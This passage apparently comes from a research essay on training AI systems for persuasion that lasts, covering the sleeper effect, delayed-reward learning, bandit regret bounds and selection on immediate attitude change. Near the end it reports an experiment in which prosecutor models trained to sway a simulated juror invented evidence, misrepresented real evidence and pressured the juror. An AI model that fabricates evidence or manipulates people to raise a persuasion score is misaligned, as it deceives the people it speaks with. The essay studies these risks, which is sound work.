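These accounts explain why influence shrinks, but under some conditions it grows. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. The researchers named this the sleeper effect. They suggested that soldiers had distrusted the film because of who made it, and had then forgotten the source sooner than the content.

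Later experiments found that most people could still name the source of a message after a delay. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the message and its source but stop connecting them. Pratkanis and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which a message and a reason to distrust it (a *discounting cue*) push opinion in opposite directions, and the cue's influence fades faster.

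Suppose a conversation is worth 10 points of support for the town's plan, but residents then learn that a property developer paid for it, which takes the 10 points away again. If the influence of the conversation halves every 30 days and the influence of the disclosure halves every 5, the net effect after *t* days is

10 × ½^(*t*/30) − 10 × ½^(*t*/5).

The change in support is 0 on the day of the conversation and 5.4 points after 10 days. It peaks at about 5.8 points, then falls to 4.8 after 30 days and little more than 1 after 90. Support rises because the doubt fades first, not because the conversation becomes more persuasive.

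Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out when the sleeper effect occurs. It occurred reliably when people picked out the important arguments as they read, learned of the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rated the source's trustworthiness. Picking out the arguments helps the message's influence last, and the other two steps make the doubt strong at first but not lasting. When the reason for doubt came first, people could argue with the message as they read it, and there was no reliable sleeper effect.

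In sixteen of the experiments, the delay fell within a session of about an hour, and the sleeper effects were weak. The seventeenth repeated an earlier experiment by Gruder and colleagues and lasted six weeks. Students read an article against the four-day working week, followed by an editor's note that new research had proved its conclusion false. Immediately afterwards, their opinions were close to those of students who hadn't read the article. When telephoned six weeks later, they were significantly more opposed to the four-day week. Only 8.4 percent of students correctly recalled what the editor's note had said.

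Kumkale and Albarracín's review shows how unusual this is. Across all 72 data sets, persuasion after a discounting cue rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. Opinions rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average persuasion did not truly grow. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources did narrow, because messages from trusted sources lost influence. Psychologists call this narrowing a *relative* sleeper effect, and a real increase in persuasion an *absolute* one. The review found an absolute effect, of about 0.25 standard deviations, only when the discounting cue came after the message and people had the ability and motivation to think about the message.

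Even that figure comes mostly from one article, since eight of the ten data sets in which the doubt came last and the topic mattered to the participants used the article on the four-day week or a shortened version of it. Gruder and colleagues also tried a message about traffic lights, which produced no growth.

The review also found that persuasion grew most where the immediate effect was smallest. The theory predicts this if the doubt has to cancel the message's effect at first. But Kumkale and Albarracín concede that the pattern may be "a statistical necessity". If an immediate rating happens to be too low, the initial effect looks small and the later growth looks large. The same kind of error affects the regression on individual changes.

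There is better evidence that fading doubt causes the sleeper effect. As Albarracín and colleagues point out, earlier researchers made the effect disappear by reminding people of the source at the later survey, or by naming it repeatedly in the message. Outside such experiments the effect seems to be rare. None of Coppock's 18 experiments showed persuasion that was absent at first and appeared later, though he grants that they probably lacked the right conditions.

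Those conditions can arise online, when someone reads a convincing false story and then sees a label that disputes it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applies the theory to these labels and reports that they help only briefly. If readers forget the label sooner than the story, the story can regain its influence without anyone repeating it.

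## Why a reward that arrives weeks later is hard to learn from

The simplest way to train an optimizer for lasting persuasion is to reward it for the effect at follow-up. In the town, the AI system would then receive a reward of 3 for its conversations instead of 10. But learning from that delayed reward is slow and takes many more people. It is also hard to tell which replies led to the reward, and by the time it arrives, both the system and the town may have changed.

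### Waiting for each round

If every round of training has to wait 30 days for its result, the system can complete about 12 rounds a year. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade simulated people, who can answer at once. They ran 182 rounds and released the version from the 60th. With real people and a 30-day survey, 60 rounds would take almost five years, and all 182 would take 15.

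The bottleneck is the wait for results, not the number of conversations. Each of those rounds used 64 conversations, so 60 rounds would need 3,840, about a fifth of the 18,978 that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected in their four experiments. A developer with enough volunteers could hold all 3,840 in the first month, but they would all test the first version of the system, because later versions can't be built until the earlier results come in.

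Twelve rounds may be plenty for simpler choices. If the town's campaign office only wants to find the best of five leaflets, it can print large batches of each and drop the weak ones after every survey. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that the number of rounds needed for this kind of choice grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials. For a million readers, that double logarithm is below 5, though the number of rounds may be a constant multiple of it. A language model doesn't choose from a fixed set of options, because every update changes the replies it can give.

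The developer could also start a new batch of conversations every day and update the model daily with the results of the batch started 30 days earlier. That allows about 335 updates in the first year, but each update then uses conversations held by a version of the model from 30 updates earlier.

### A weaker signal

To choose between two persuaders, such as two versions of a model, a developer has to detect the difference between their effects. Let *δ* be that difference on the day and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise in people's ratings. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × *σ*² ÷ *δ*² people.

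If a share *ρ* of the difference remains at the follow-up, the developer has to detect *ρδ* instead, which takes 1 ÷ *ρ*² times as many answers. If only a fraction *r* of people come back, the developer also has to start with 1 ÷ *r* times as many people. With unchanged noise, the sample therefore grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (*ρ*²*r*).

In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 people returned after five weeks, so *r* was 0.66. Roughly 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect in Britain remained after a month, which makes the factor 1 ÷ (0.40² × 0.66), or about 9. With the 14 percent that remained after five to ten months, the factor is about 77.

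The table applies these factors to three differences that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on the day. It assumes a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the town.

| What differed | Difference on the day | People per group, same day | With 40% left | With 14% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4o | 3.50 points | 800 | 7,600 | 62,000 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 points | 1,800 | 17,000 | 141,000 |
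| Reward model added to companies' own models | 0.63 points | 25,000 | 234,000 | 1.9 million |

Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce all of these numbers. It would leave the factors unchanged if it removed the same amount of noise at both dates. For comparison, the three British experiments had 76,977 participants in total.

The assumption that noise per person stays the same fits the immigration experiment well. Losing a third of the participants would then have raised the standard error of the chatbot's effect from 0.027 to 0.033, and the actual figure after five weeks was 0.032.

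Choosing *ρ* takes more care because it applies to the difference between persuaders, which may fade more slowly or quickly than the effects themselves. After five to ten months, 14 percent of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 27 percent of their lead over humans. Using that 27 percent and the study's 69 percent return rate, the factor for comparing AI with humans is about 20. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the smaller differences in the table, which are the ones an optimizer would mostly work with.

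### Finding the cause

Random assignment keeps a month of news, neighbours and rival messages from biasing the comparison of averages. But these influences still add noise to each person's result, and a training procedure uses those results as labels for single conversations.

Suppose conversations differ in quality, so their effects on residents' ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points, while all other influences have a standard deviation of 15. On the day of the conversation, these differences in quality account for 16 ÷ (16 + 225), or about 7 percent, of the variance in residents' changes. If 30 percent of each effect remains after a month and the standard deviation of the other influences has grown to 20 points, they account for only 0.4 percent. The developer can then learn almost nothing about whether a conversation was good from seeing that the resident's support has risen by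 25 points.

This extra noise can be substantial. In the British data, the interval around GPT-4o's effect was a third wider after a month than on the day among the same participants, so the variance of the noise had risen by about 77 percent. That increase raises the formula's factor for the experiment from about 12 to about 21.

Even a perfectly precise follow-up would not show which of the system's seven replies produced the remaining 3 points. The developer could test this by randomly replacing some replies with neutral ones and comparing the results a month later. But if the seven replies contributed equally, each would account for about 0.43 points, and detecting an effect a seventh as large takes 49 times as many people as detecting the full 3 points.

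Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of delay. In the first, an action pays off only if the right actions follow, as when a player picks up a key and must later open a door. In the second, the outcome is slow to appear, and later decisions hardly affect it. The follow-up survey is closer to the second kind, since the AI system makes no more decisions after saying goodbye. That should make learning easier, but most methods of assigning credit favour recent actions, so they would tend to credit the goodbye over anything the system said earlier.

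They also describe a method, by Mesnard and colleagues, that separates an action's contribution from luck by accounting for something about the future that the action could not have influenced, such as the weather. In the town, the developer could adjust for what the local newspaper printed that month. Adjusting for what each resident read would be riskier, because a persuasive conversation may have led people to read the newspaper.

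### Results that are out of date

AI developers replace their models quickly. Chen and colleagues ran their five-week follow-up on conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their second experiment. A follow-up result may be accurate but describe a model nobody intends to use any more.

Engineers already deal with a milder form of this when they train language models. To save time, one set of computers produces answers while another updates the model, so the updates rely on answers from earlier versions. *GAC* (2026) tested the effect of this lag on reasoning problems. With a lag of 16 updates, its corrected method scored 53.7 percent with one model, against 53.8 percent for training with no lag. At 32 updates, the standard method collapsed, while the corrected one stayed stable. Updating a model daily using a survey taken 30 days later would produce a lag of about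 30 updates.

A common correction gives an old reply more weight if the current model is more likely to produce it than the old model was. These weights multiply over a conversation. If the current model is twice as likely to give each of seven replies, the conversation gets a weight of 2⁷, or 128, and a few such conversations can dominate the training. *COPC* (2026) points out that reweighting is also incomplete, because training compares each reply with the usual result from that point on, and the old data reflect the old model's results. *COPC* corrects for both the change in replies and the change in usual results, and its gains persist when the model that produced the data is 64 updates behind.

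These methods work because the developer has both versions of the model and can calculate how their behaviour differs, which isn't possible for the audience. If the town has had a bus strike since the conversations, no record shows how the residents as they were last month would have answered today.

Vernade, György and Mann (2020) analyze the extreme case in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*. If people's responses change abruptly every 30 days and each result takes 30 days to arrive, every result is out of date by the time it arrives and no learning is possible. An immediate signal can make learning possible, but only if its relationship to the late result stays the same while everything else changes.

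### What credit-assignment methods can do

The standard way to weigh rewards that arrive at different times in reinforcement learning is a *discount factor*, *γ*, which is a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps later counts for *γ*ᵏ times its value. If a step is one day and *γ* is 0.99, the town's 3 points after 30 days count as 3 × 0.99³⁰, or about 2.2. If *γ* is 0.9, they count as about 0.13. A low *γ* makes learning easier mainly because late rewards then count for very little, so a developer who wants the late reward would set *γ* to 1, which doesn't make learning any easier.

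Another approach is to learn from changes in predictions before the outcome is known. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, the forecaster can raise the prediction for days like that Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton shows that such methods can learn faster than methods that compare every forecast with the final result.

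But the advantage depends on partial information arriving along the way. Sutton calls problems like this multi-step, and says that on single-step problems the method is no different from ordinary learning. The town's developer learns nothing about the residents between the end of the conversation and the survey a month later, so that month is a single step. Weekly surveys would divide it into several steps, but they would cost more money and lead more residents to drop out. Repeatedly asking people for their opinions might also change those opinions.

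Some of Sutton's methods also adjust earlier predictions less. If the weight halves with every step back, the first of seven replies gets 1/64 of the adjustment that the seventh gets. Pignatelli and colleagues warn about this preference for recent actions.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach, called *reward redistribution*. It trains a model to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of events, then gives each event a reward equal to the change in the prediction at that point. Suppose the predicted one-month effect starts at 0 and, after each of the seven replies, is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 2.4, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.0. The fourth reply gets 1.9 of the 3 points, while the third and fifth get nothing.

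The rewards still add up to 3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward this way doesn't change which behaviour is best. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned exponentially faster than several alternatives, including Sutton's.

The proof concerns a process with a finite number of possible situations, and the method learns from completed sequences in which every event is recorded. The developer has the transcript but no record of what happened during the following month. A model could still learn to predict the follow-up result from the transcript alone, but training it would take thousands of follow-up results, with all the noise and dropout described above. Redistributing 3 points among seven replies doesn't make the total any easier to measure.

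The model may also credit the wrong reply. A resident who says "I hadn't thought of that" may be more likely to support the plan a month later. If so, the model will credit the reply just before that remark, even if that reply only reminded the resident of an argument made three replies earlier.

### What delayed-feedback guarantees assume

Mathematicians have studied delayed rewards most thoroughly in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. They measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that a delay adds a fixed amount to the regret if each option's rewards always come from the same distribution, but multiplies the regret if the rewards can change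 arbitrarily.

The number of results still outstanding matters most in their analysis. Suppose a national campaign tests two messages in 1,000 conversations a day for 1,000 days, and every result takes 30 days to arrive. About 30,000 results are outstanding at any time. If people's responses are stable, the delay causes at most about 30,000 extra uses of the worse message in the million conversations.

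The weaker signal is a much bigger problem. For one standard algorithm, Joulani and colleagues' bound on uses of the worse message is about 8 log *n* ÷ Δ², not counting those due to the delay. Here *n* is the number of conversations and Δ is the difference between the messages on a scale from 0 to 1. If the messages differ by 2 points out of 100, the bound is about 276,000 uses. If only 40 percent of that difference remains at the follow-up, the bound grows by 1 ÷ *ρ*², the same factor as in the sample-size formula, and reaches 1.7 million. That is more than the campaign's total number of conversations, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. These are worst-case limits, and real algorithms may do much better.

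If people's responses can change arbitrarily, the same delay multiplies a typical regret bound by about 173 (the square root of 30,001). Later algorithms do somewhat better. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) give a bound that comes to about 122 times the regret without delay in this example. They also find that early signals don't help if the link between the signal and the final result can change arbitrarily.

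The milder, additive cost depends on several assumptions, and a follow-up survey satisfies only some of them.

| Assumption | With a one-month survey |
|---|---|
| The options form a fixed, finite list | True for five leaflets, false for a model that writes new replies |
| Each option works equally well throughout | False if the news or the audience changes |
| Earlier choices don't affect later results | False if residents discuss the conversations with each other |
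| The length of the delay doesn't depend on the result | True for those who answer on schedule, doubtful for those who never answer |
| Each result arrives with a record of the choice it belongs to | True if the survey identifies its participants |

Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) treats stable and arbitrarily changing rewards together, but still assumes that each result is labelled with its round and that the learner's choices don't affect the delays. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) deals with options that share features, so that a result for one option gives information about others. This is closer to the case of a model that writes new messages from familiar elements. The paper finds that the shared structure is much harder to exploit when the delay depends on the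 result.

*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) allows for delays that depend on the result and for results that never arrive, as when people skip the follow-up. Han's algorithm counts a missing result as the best possible one until it arrives. The basic guarantee holds if the share of missing results for each inferior option is smaller than the gap between that option and the best one. If two messages differ by 1 point out of 100, more than 99 percent of the people who got the worse one would have to answer.

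That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Han also proves that in some cases no algorithm can succeed. For example, two messages might have identical results among the people who answer, while 5 percent of the people who got each message never answer. The missing people who got the first message might all support the plan and those who got the second might all oppose it, or the reverse. The data would look the same either way, so even an unlimited number of conversations couldn't reveal which message is better. With a third of the participants missing, as in the immigration experiment, the missing answers could in theory hide a difference of 34 percentage points. Real dropouts are unlikely to be so extreme, but the differences between messages after a month are often smaller than 2 points.

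### Scoring every turn

Liu and colleagues avoid both the waiting and the single late score by giving a reward after every reply. A language model plays the person to be persuaded, who has worries and reasons to resist. After each turn, the researchers ask the model three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation, such as whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. They calculate a belief score between −1 and 1 from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the reward for the turn is half the change in that score.

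Suppose the score starts at −0.9 and moves to −0.5, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 over four turns. The reward for each turn is half the change in score, so the rewards are 0.2, −0.05, 0.45 and 0.2. The persuader learns that its third reply helped most and its second did slight harm, which it could not have learned from a single reward at the end.

Liu and colleagues combined these rewards with a final reward based on the simulated person's decision and the quality of the persuader's strategy. In 120 test scenarios, the resulting system won full agreement in 52.5 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a system that received only the final reward. Most of the gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided.

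A system trained on the turn-by-turn rewards alone won full agreement in only 19.2 percent of the scenarios, though it often got a conditional yes. It had learned to make the simulated person more receptive without getting a decision. Doubling the weight of the turn-by-turn rewards in the combined version also cut full agreement, to at most 30 percent. So even within one conversation, rewarding intermediate progress can make a system less likely to achieve the result its developers want.

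Liu and colleagues have not tested the system on people, and its success depended on which model played the listener. In a smaller test, it won full agreement 52 percent of the time with the model it had trained against, 75 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The main limitation for lasting persuasion is that the total reward depends only on the simulated person's belief before the conversation and at the end of it. In the example, the four rewards add up to 0.8, half the difference between the first score and the last, because the intermediate scores always cancel out. Two conversations that start and finish at the same scores therefore get the same total, even if one would leave a lasting impression on a real person and the other would be forgotten within days.

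A developer could try to fix this by adding the follow-up as one more step. In the town, the scores for the seven replies would add up to 10, and a month later an eighth score of −7 would arrive. The total would then be the correct 3, but the developer still wouldn't know which of the seven replies caused the loss.

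## How training on immediate change can favour short-lived effects

A developer who can't wait a month for each reward can train on the change measured at the end of the conversation. This is a problem only if the messages with the largest immediate effects are not the ones with the largest lasting effects, and simple algebra shows when that happens.

### How selection divides a gain

Let *D* be the lasting part of a message's effect, measured at one month, and *T* the transient part. The immediate effect is *D* + *T*, and both parts vary from message to message. An optimizer that compares immediate effects picks messages with a high *D* + *T*. On average, each point it gains in immediate effect changes the lasting effect by

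slope = Cov(*D*, *D* + *T*) ÷ Var(*D* + *T*) = (Var *D* + Cov(*D*, *T*)) ÷ Var(*D* + *T*).

This is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting *D* from *D* + *T*. If *D* and *T* are jointly normal, it applies however strict the selection is.

Suppose the lasting parts have a standard deviation of 1 point, the transient parts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two are independent. The slope is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so for every point that selection adds to the immediate effect, a fifth of a point is left after a month.

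Suppose the town's system drafts 12 versions of its argument and uses the one with the largest immediate effect. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the immediate effects here have a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. The chosen version's immediate effect is therefore about 13.6 points instead of 10, and its lasting effect is 3.7 instead of 3. If the system could choose by lasting effect, the lasting effect would be 4.6.

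The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the lasting parts have a standard deviation of 1, and the average draft has an immediate effect of 10 and a lasting effect of 3.

| How *D* and *T* are related | Cov(*D*, *T*) | Slope | Winner's immediate effect | Winner's lasting effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message keeps 30% | 2.33 | 0.30 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 30% |
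| Independent | 0 | 0.20 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Strongly opposed | −1.5 | −0.25 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 20% |

In the first case, messages rank the same on both dates, so the message with the largest immediate effect also has the largest lasting effect. In the second, selection lowers the retained share but still raises the lasting effect, so a campaign that cares about support next month does better than if it had picked a draft at random. A falling retained share therefore doesn't prove that the training did harm.

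In the third case, the slope is negative, and each extra point gained on the day comes with a quarter of a point less later. The slope turns negative when the covariance between the lasting part *D* and the transient part *T* falls below −Var *D*. This can happen only if *T* varies more than *D*, because a correlation can't go below −1.

The lasting and short-lived parts of the immediate change could be positively or negatively related. A clear message that holds people's attention should increase both. But in a short conversation, sentences that make a familiar concern feel urgent leave less room for sentences that give people something new to remember.

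The transient part of an effect is negative if the effect grows after the conversation. Teng and colleagues report a possible case. On their index of how far people moved in the chatbot's direction, the gap between the persuasive and the neutral chatbot rose from 0.107 at first to 0.128 two weeks later. This is weak evidence, because the increase is tiny and the experiment was small. An optimizer that scored people on the day of the conversation would undervalue any message that worked this way.

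### When two messages change places

Suppose the town's system can choose between two messages. One reminds residents that exhaust fumes harm children's lungs, and the other describes a neighbouring town where shops gained customers after a similar ban.

| Message | Immediate effect | Lasting part | Transient part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's lungs | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Shops in the next town | 8 | 4 | 4 |

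An optimizer rewarded for support measured on the same day would choose the first message, and by the end of the month that message would have half the support that the second would have produced. Surveying more people, or measuring their support more precisely, would only make the optimizer more likely to choose the wrong message.

The second message overtakes the first if its proportional advantage in retained share is greater than the first's proportional advantage in immediate effect. Here the second message retains three times as large a share (50 percent against 17), while the first has 1.5 times the immediate effect. Coppock's averages give some idea of real differences. The messages he expected to last retained 58 percent of their effect, and those he expected to fade retained 37 percent (without the one dominant experiment). A message of the fading kind would therefore need about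 1.6 times the immediate effect to finish level.

Choosing from more drafts can reduce the lasting effect of the winner when a few drafts have unusually large short-lived effects. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an appeal that adds 10 points on the day and nothing after a month, and that the drafts otherwise differ only in their lasting parts, as before. If the system picks the best of 12 drafts, the winner usually lacks the appeal, and selection raises the lasting effect by an average of 1.4 points. If it picks the best of 500, the winner is almost certainly one of the five or so drafts that contain the appeal. Choosing among so few raises the lasting effect by an average of only 1.1 points, although the immediate effect rises by about 11.

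### What training has rewarded so far

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is the best-documented case with human participants. The researchers cut each of the 56,283 conversations from their first experiment into partial conversations and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each part, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To limit overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. All four targets describe what happened before the participant left the survey.

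In the second experiment, the reward model chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn, much as the town's system chose among its drafts. Open-source models gained 2.32 points, and one small model rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models may write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

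Nobody knows how much of either gain lasted. The version of the study published in *Science* reports only one follow-up, from the first experiment, which took place before the reward model existed. If the extra 2.32 points faded at the same rate as GPT-4o's overall effect in that follow-up, 0.8 to 1 point would have remained after a month. But that rate is an average across the whole effect, and the share of the extra points that lasted could be much smaller.

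The training also increased the number of factual claims per conversation by 1.15 and reduced the proportion that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell by a similar amount, but it became no more persuasive.

An immediate reward is unlikely to detect false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people felt the persuader had made things up. A false claim could still shorten an effect if people later learn the truth, since a correction can reverse a belief that an AI conversation has created. Without a correction, there is no obvious reason for the effect of a false claim to fade sooner than that of a true one.

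Hackenburg and colleagues also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. They chose the quarter of conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their background and earlier views would predict, leaving out the weakest models. This training raised persuasion by an insignificant 0.26 points. One likely reason is that how much a person changes their mind depends mostly on things other than the quality of the conversation. With the figures used earlier for the town, where quality accounts for 7 percent of the variance, people in the top quarter moved almost 20 points more than average, but their conversations were only about 1.3 points better.

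A later experiment had the opposite result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and that a further stage of *preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, added nothing. The researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance. The two studies differ on which method works, but both measure success by attitude change.

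Some scores are even worse measures of lasting persuasion than immediate change is. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for assessing the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly by asking raters how persuasive its messages seemed. Such ratings rarely correlate with how much messages actually persuade people, so a system trained on them might not even learn to produce the 10-point change.

### A simulated juror and invented evidence

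Other developers train against simulated listeners. Liu and colleagues calculated a reward for each turn from such a listener's beliefs, and these rewards stop when the conversation ends. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined what else changes when a system learns from such a reward. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor, using a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. After each of the prosecutor's three messages, the juror reported the probability that it would vote to convict.

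The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. With a stubborn juror, whose probability started at 0.1, the largest possible shift was 0.9. Training for 100 steps increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two prosecutors and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Over the same 100 steps, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. They also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror. They invented more claims even in role-plays they hadn't trained on, which involved selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

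To find out why, the researchers compared 8,800 attempts at persuasion, adjusting for the strength of each case. Inventing evidence was among the tactics most closely associated with a large shift, but ordinary logical argument was also associated with one. The reward gave both the same credit, so training could favour whichever tactic the model found more easily.

The selection formula also applies to qualities that the score leaves out. For each point gained in the score, any such quality *Q* changes by Cov(*Q*, score) ÷ Var(score). Honesty declined in the Old Bailey experiment because dishonest messages tended to score higher. How long the persuasion lasts is better protected than honesty, because the lasting part is included in the immediate effect and so adds Var *D* to the numerator. We therefore can't infer from the experiment whether training on immediate change makes persuasion fade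 faster, and the simulation included no later period in which the juror could forget.

The remedy for dishonest tactics is also hard to apply to short-lived persuasion. Warning the prosecutors against such tactics, or first training them on honest examples, helped at the start, but much of the benefit disappeared as training went on. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic found in the transcript worked better. The juror's model, in a second role as auditor, looked for these tactics. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut their number by more than half, but it also limited the gain in persuasion, with the juror's average shift rising by only about 27 percent. Wei and colleagues could impose this penalty because an invented piece of evidence is visible as soon as the prosecutor mentions it, whereas nobody can check a transcript in the same way for persuasion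 that will fade by next month.

### Whether immediate rankings survive

For two messages, the slope is the share of one message's immediate lead over the other that remains at the follow-up. Four experiments on AI persuasion allow at least a rough estimate of the slope.

In the first British experiment, some people talked with GPT-4o and others read a 200-word message it had written. After a month, the message's effect had fallen from 6.05 points to 3.00, and the conversation's had fallen to 3.17. In a direct comparison, the conversation's lead shrank from 2.94 points to about 0.1. A developer who chose by immediate effect would prefer the conversation, even though the message was almost as persuasive after a month and took people much less time.

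The lead shrank significantly (*p* = 0.019), but this doesn't prove that rankings don't last. If conversation and text had kept the same share of their initial effects, the lead would still have shrunk, to about 1 point. If the errors at the two dates are independent, the interval for the later lead runs from about −1.7 to 1.9 points, which includes both 1 and zero. The retained shares of 36 and 50 percent could therefore differ by chance.

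The second comparison concerns false beliefs about psychology. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 adults who believed at least one common myth, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Some discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with the AI about something else. The AI conversation reduced belief more than the textbook passage did, both immediately and after 10 days. By two months, according to the researchers, the two effects had converged, and both were still larger than the effect of the unrelated chat.

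In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the experiment and found much less convergence. The AI's lead over the textbook was 9.77 points at first and had changed by only about 1.6 points two months later, so at least about 8 points of the lead remained.

Lost precision may explain why the two appeared to converge. Corbett and Tangen planned for at least 75 people per group at the later surveys. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap between two groups of 75 would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a true gap of 8 points would fail to reach significance about half the time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that a lead can change because the comparison group's answers change. If textbook readers kept thinking about the passage and gave up more of their belief, the AI's lead would shrink even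 if the AI's effect did not fade.

| Comparison | Immediate lead | Later lead | Share of the lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation over GPT-4o text | 2.94 points | 0.1 after 1 month | About 3%, very uncertain |
| AI conversation over textbook | 9.77 points | About 8 or more after 2 months | Over 80% |
| AI over human persuaders | 5.6 points | 1.5 after 5–10 months | 27% |
| Chatbot over teacher's video | 0.014 on a 5-point scale | 0.010 after 5 weeks | Too small to estimate |

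The third row is the best evidence that a ranking based on immediate effects can last, because the later lead is clearly above zero. In the last row, the chatbot and the video were tied from the start, so there was hardly a ranking to preserve, but the result shows that two very different kinds of message can keep nearly the same share of their effect.

None of the four clearly found a reversal. Coppock's comparison of arguments suggests that the share of the initial effect that lasts can differ enough between arguments to cause one. The exercise in which people argued against their own view may be an example, but neither result is secure.

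Research on learning offers a closer parallel to the third case in the first table. Psychologists have long known that performance during practice can be a poor guide to what people retain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a classroom experiment in which unrestricted help from an AI system greatly improved students' practice scores in mathematics but seemed to lower their scores on a later exam without AI. A tutor designed to guide students also greatly improved practice scores, with no detectable difference on the exam. A school that chose its software by practice scores could therefore make its students slightly worse at mathematics. But the evidence of harm depends on how researchers calculate the uncertainty. The practice scores also include work that the AI did for the students, whereas a changed opinion is the person's own, even if it doesn't last.

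### When the immediate effect is good enough

The case for training on immediate change is that it can be a good guide without being a perfect one. Suppose a message's retained share is unrelated to the size of its immediate effect. Let *a* be the spread of immediate effects between messages and *b* the spread of retained shares, each as a proportion of its average. Choosing by immediate effect then captures roughly

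*a* ÷ √(*a*² + *b*²)

of the lasting gain that the optimizer would get by choosing on exact one-month results. If immediate effects vary by 20 percent and retained shares by 10 percent, it captures 89 percent of the gain. If both vary by 20 percent, it captures 71 percent, and if retained shares vary by 40 percent, it captures 45 percent.

Real one-month results are noisy. In the earlier example, where 40 percent of the effect remained and a third of the participants dropped out, a developer needed about nine times as many participants to compare two persuaders after a month as on the same day. With the same budget, an immediate reward that captures 71 percent of the possible gain could easily work better than a delayed one that mostly measures noise.

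Rewarding immediate change may also increase lasting persuasion. The instruction that made AI models most persuasive in Britain was to concentrate on information, and Coppock found that the effects of new information tend to outlast those of a change of emphasis. If both results hold generally, an optimizer that learns to give people more facts increases both the lasting and the short-lived parts of the effect.

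I put less weight on that argument than on the first, because more than half of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations was gone after a month. The same British experiments also tested instructions based on deep canvassing, and models that followed them were less persuasive on the day than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. An optimizer would therefore drop those instructions, even though deep canvassing by people still had an effect after three months. It is unknown whether the AI version's effect would also have lasted.

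The first argument depends on how much the share of the effect that lasts varies between conversations. Even modest differences can matter, because optimization usually produces modest gains. The reward model raised the effect of open-source models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. If the original conversations kept 40 percent of their effect after a month and the selected ones kept 30 percent, both would end at 2.9 points, and the gain would be lost. In the first British experiment, the difference in the share retained between conversation and text was larger than 10 percentage points, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether such differences are common.

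### The data that would decide

Few existing studies can show how long persuasion lasts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments involve a single encounter, such as having participants rate one fixed message, and calls for studies that follow people over time.

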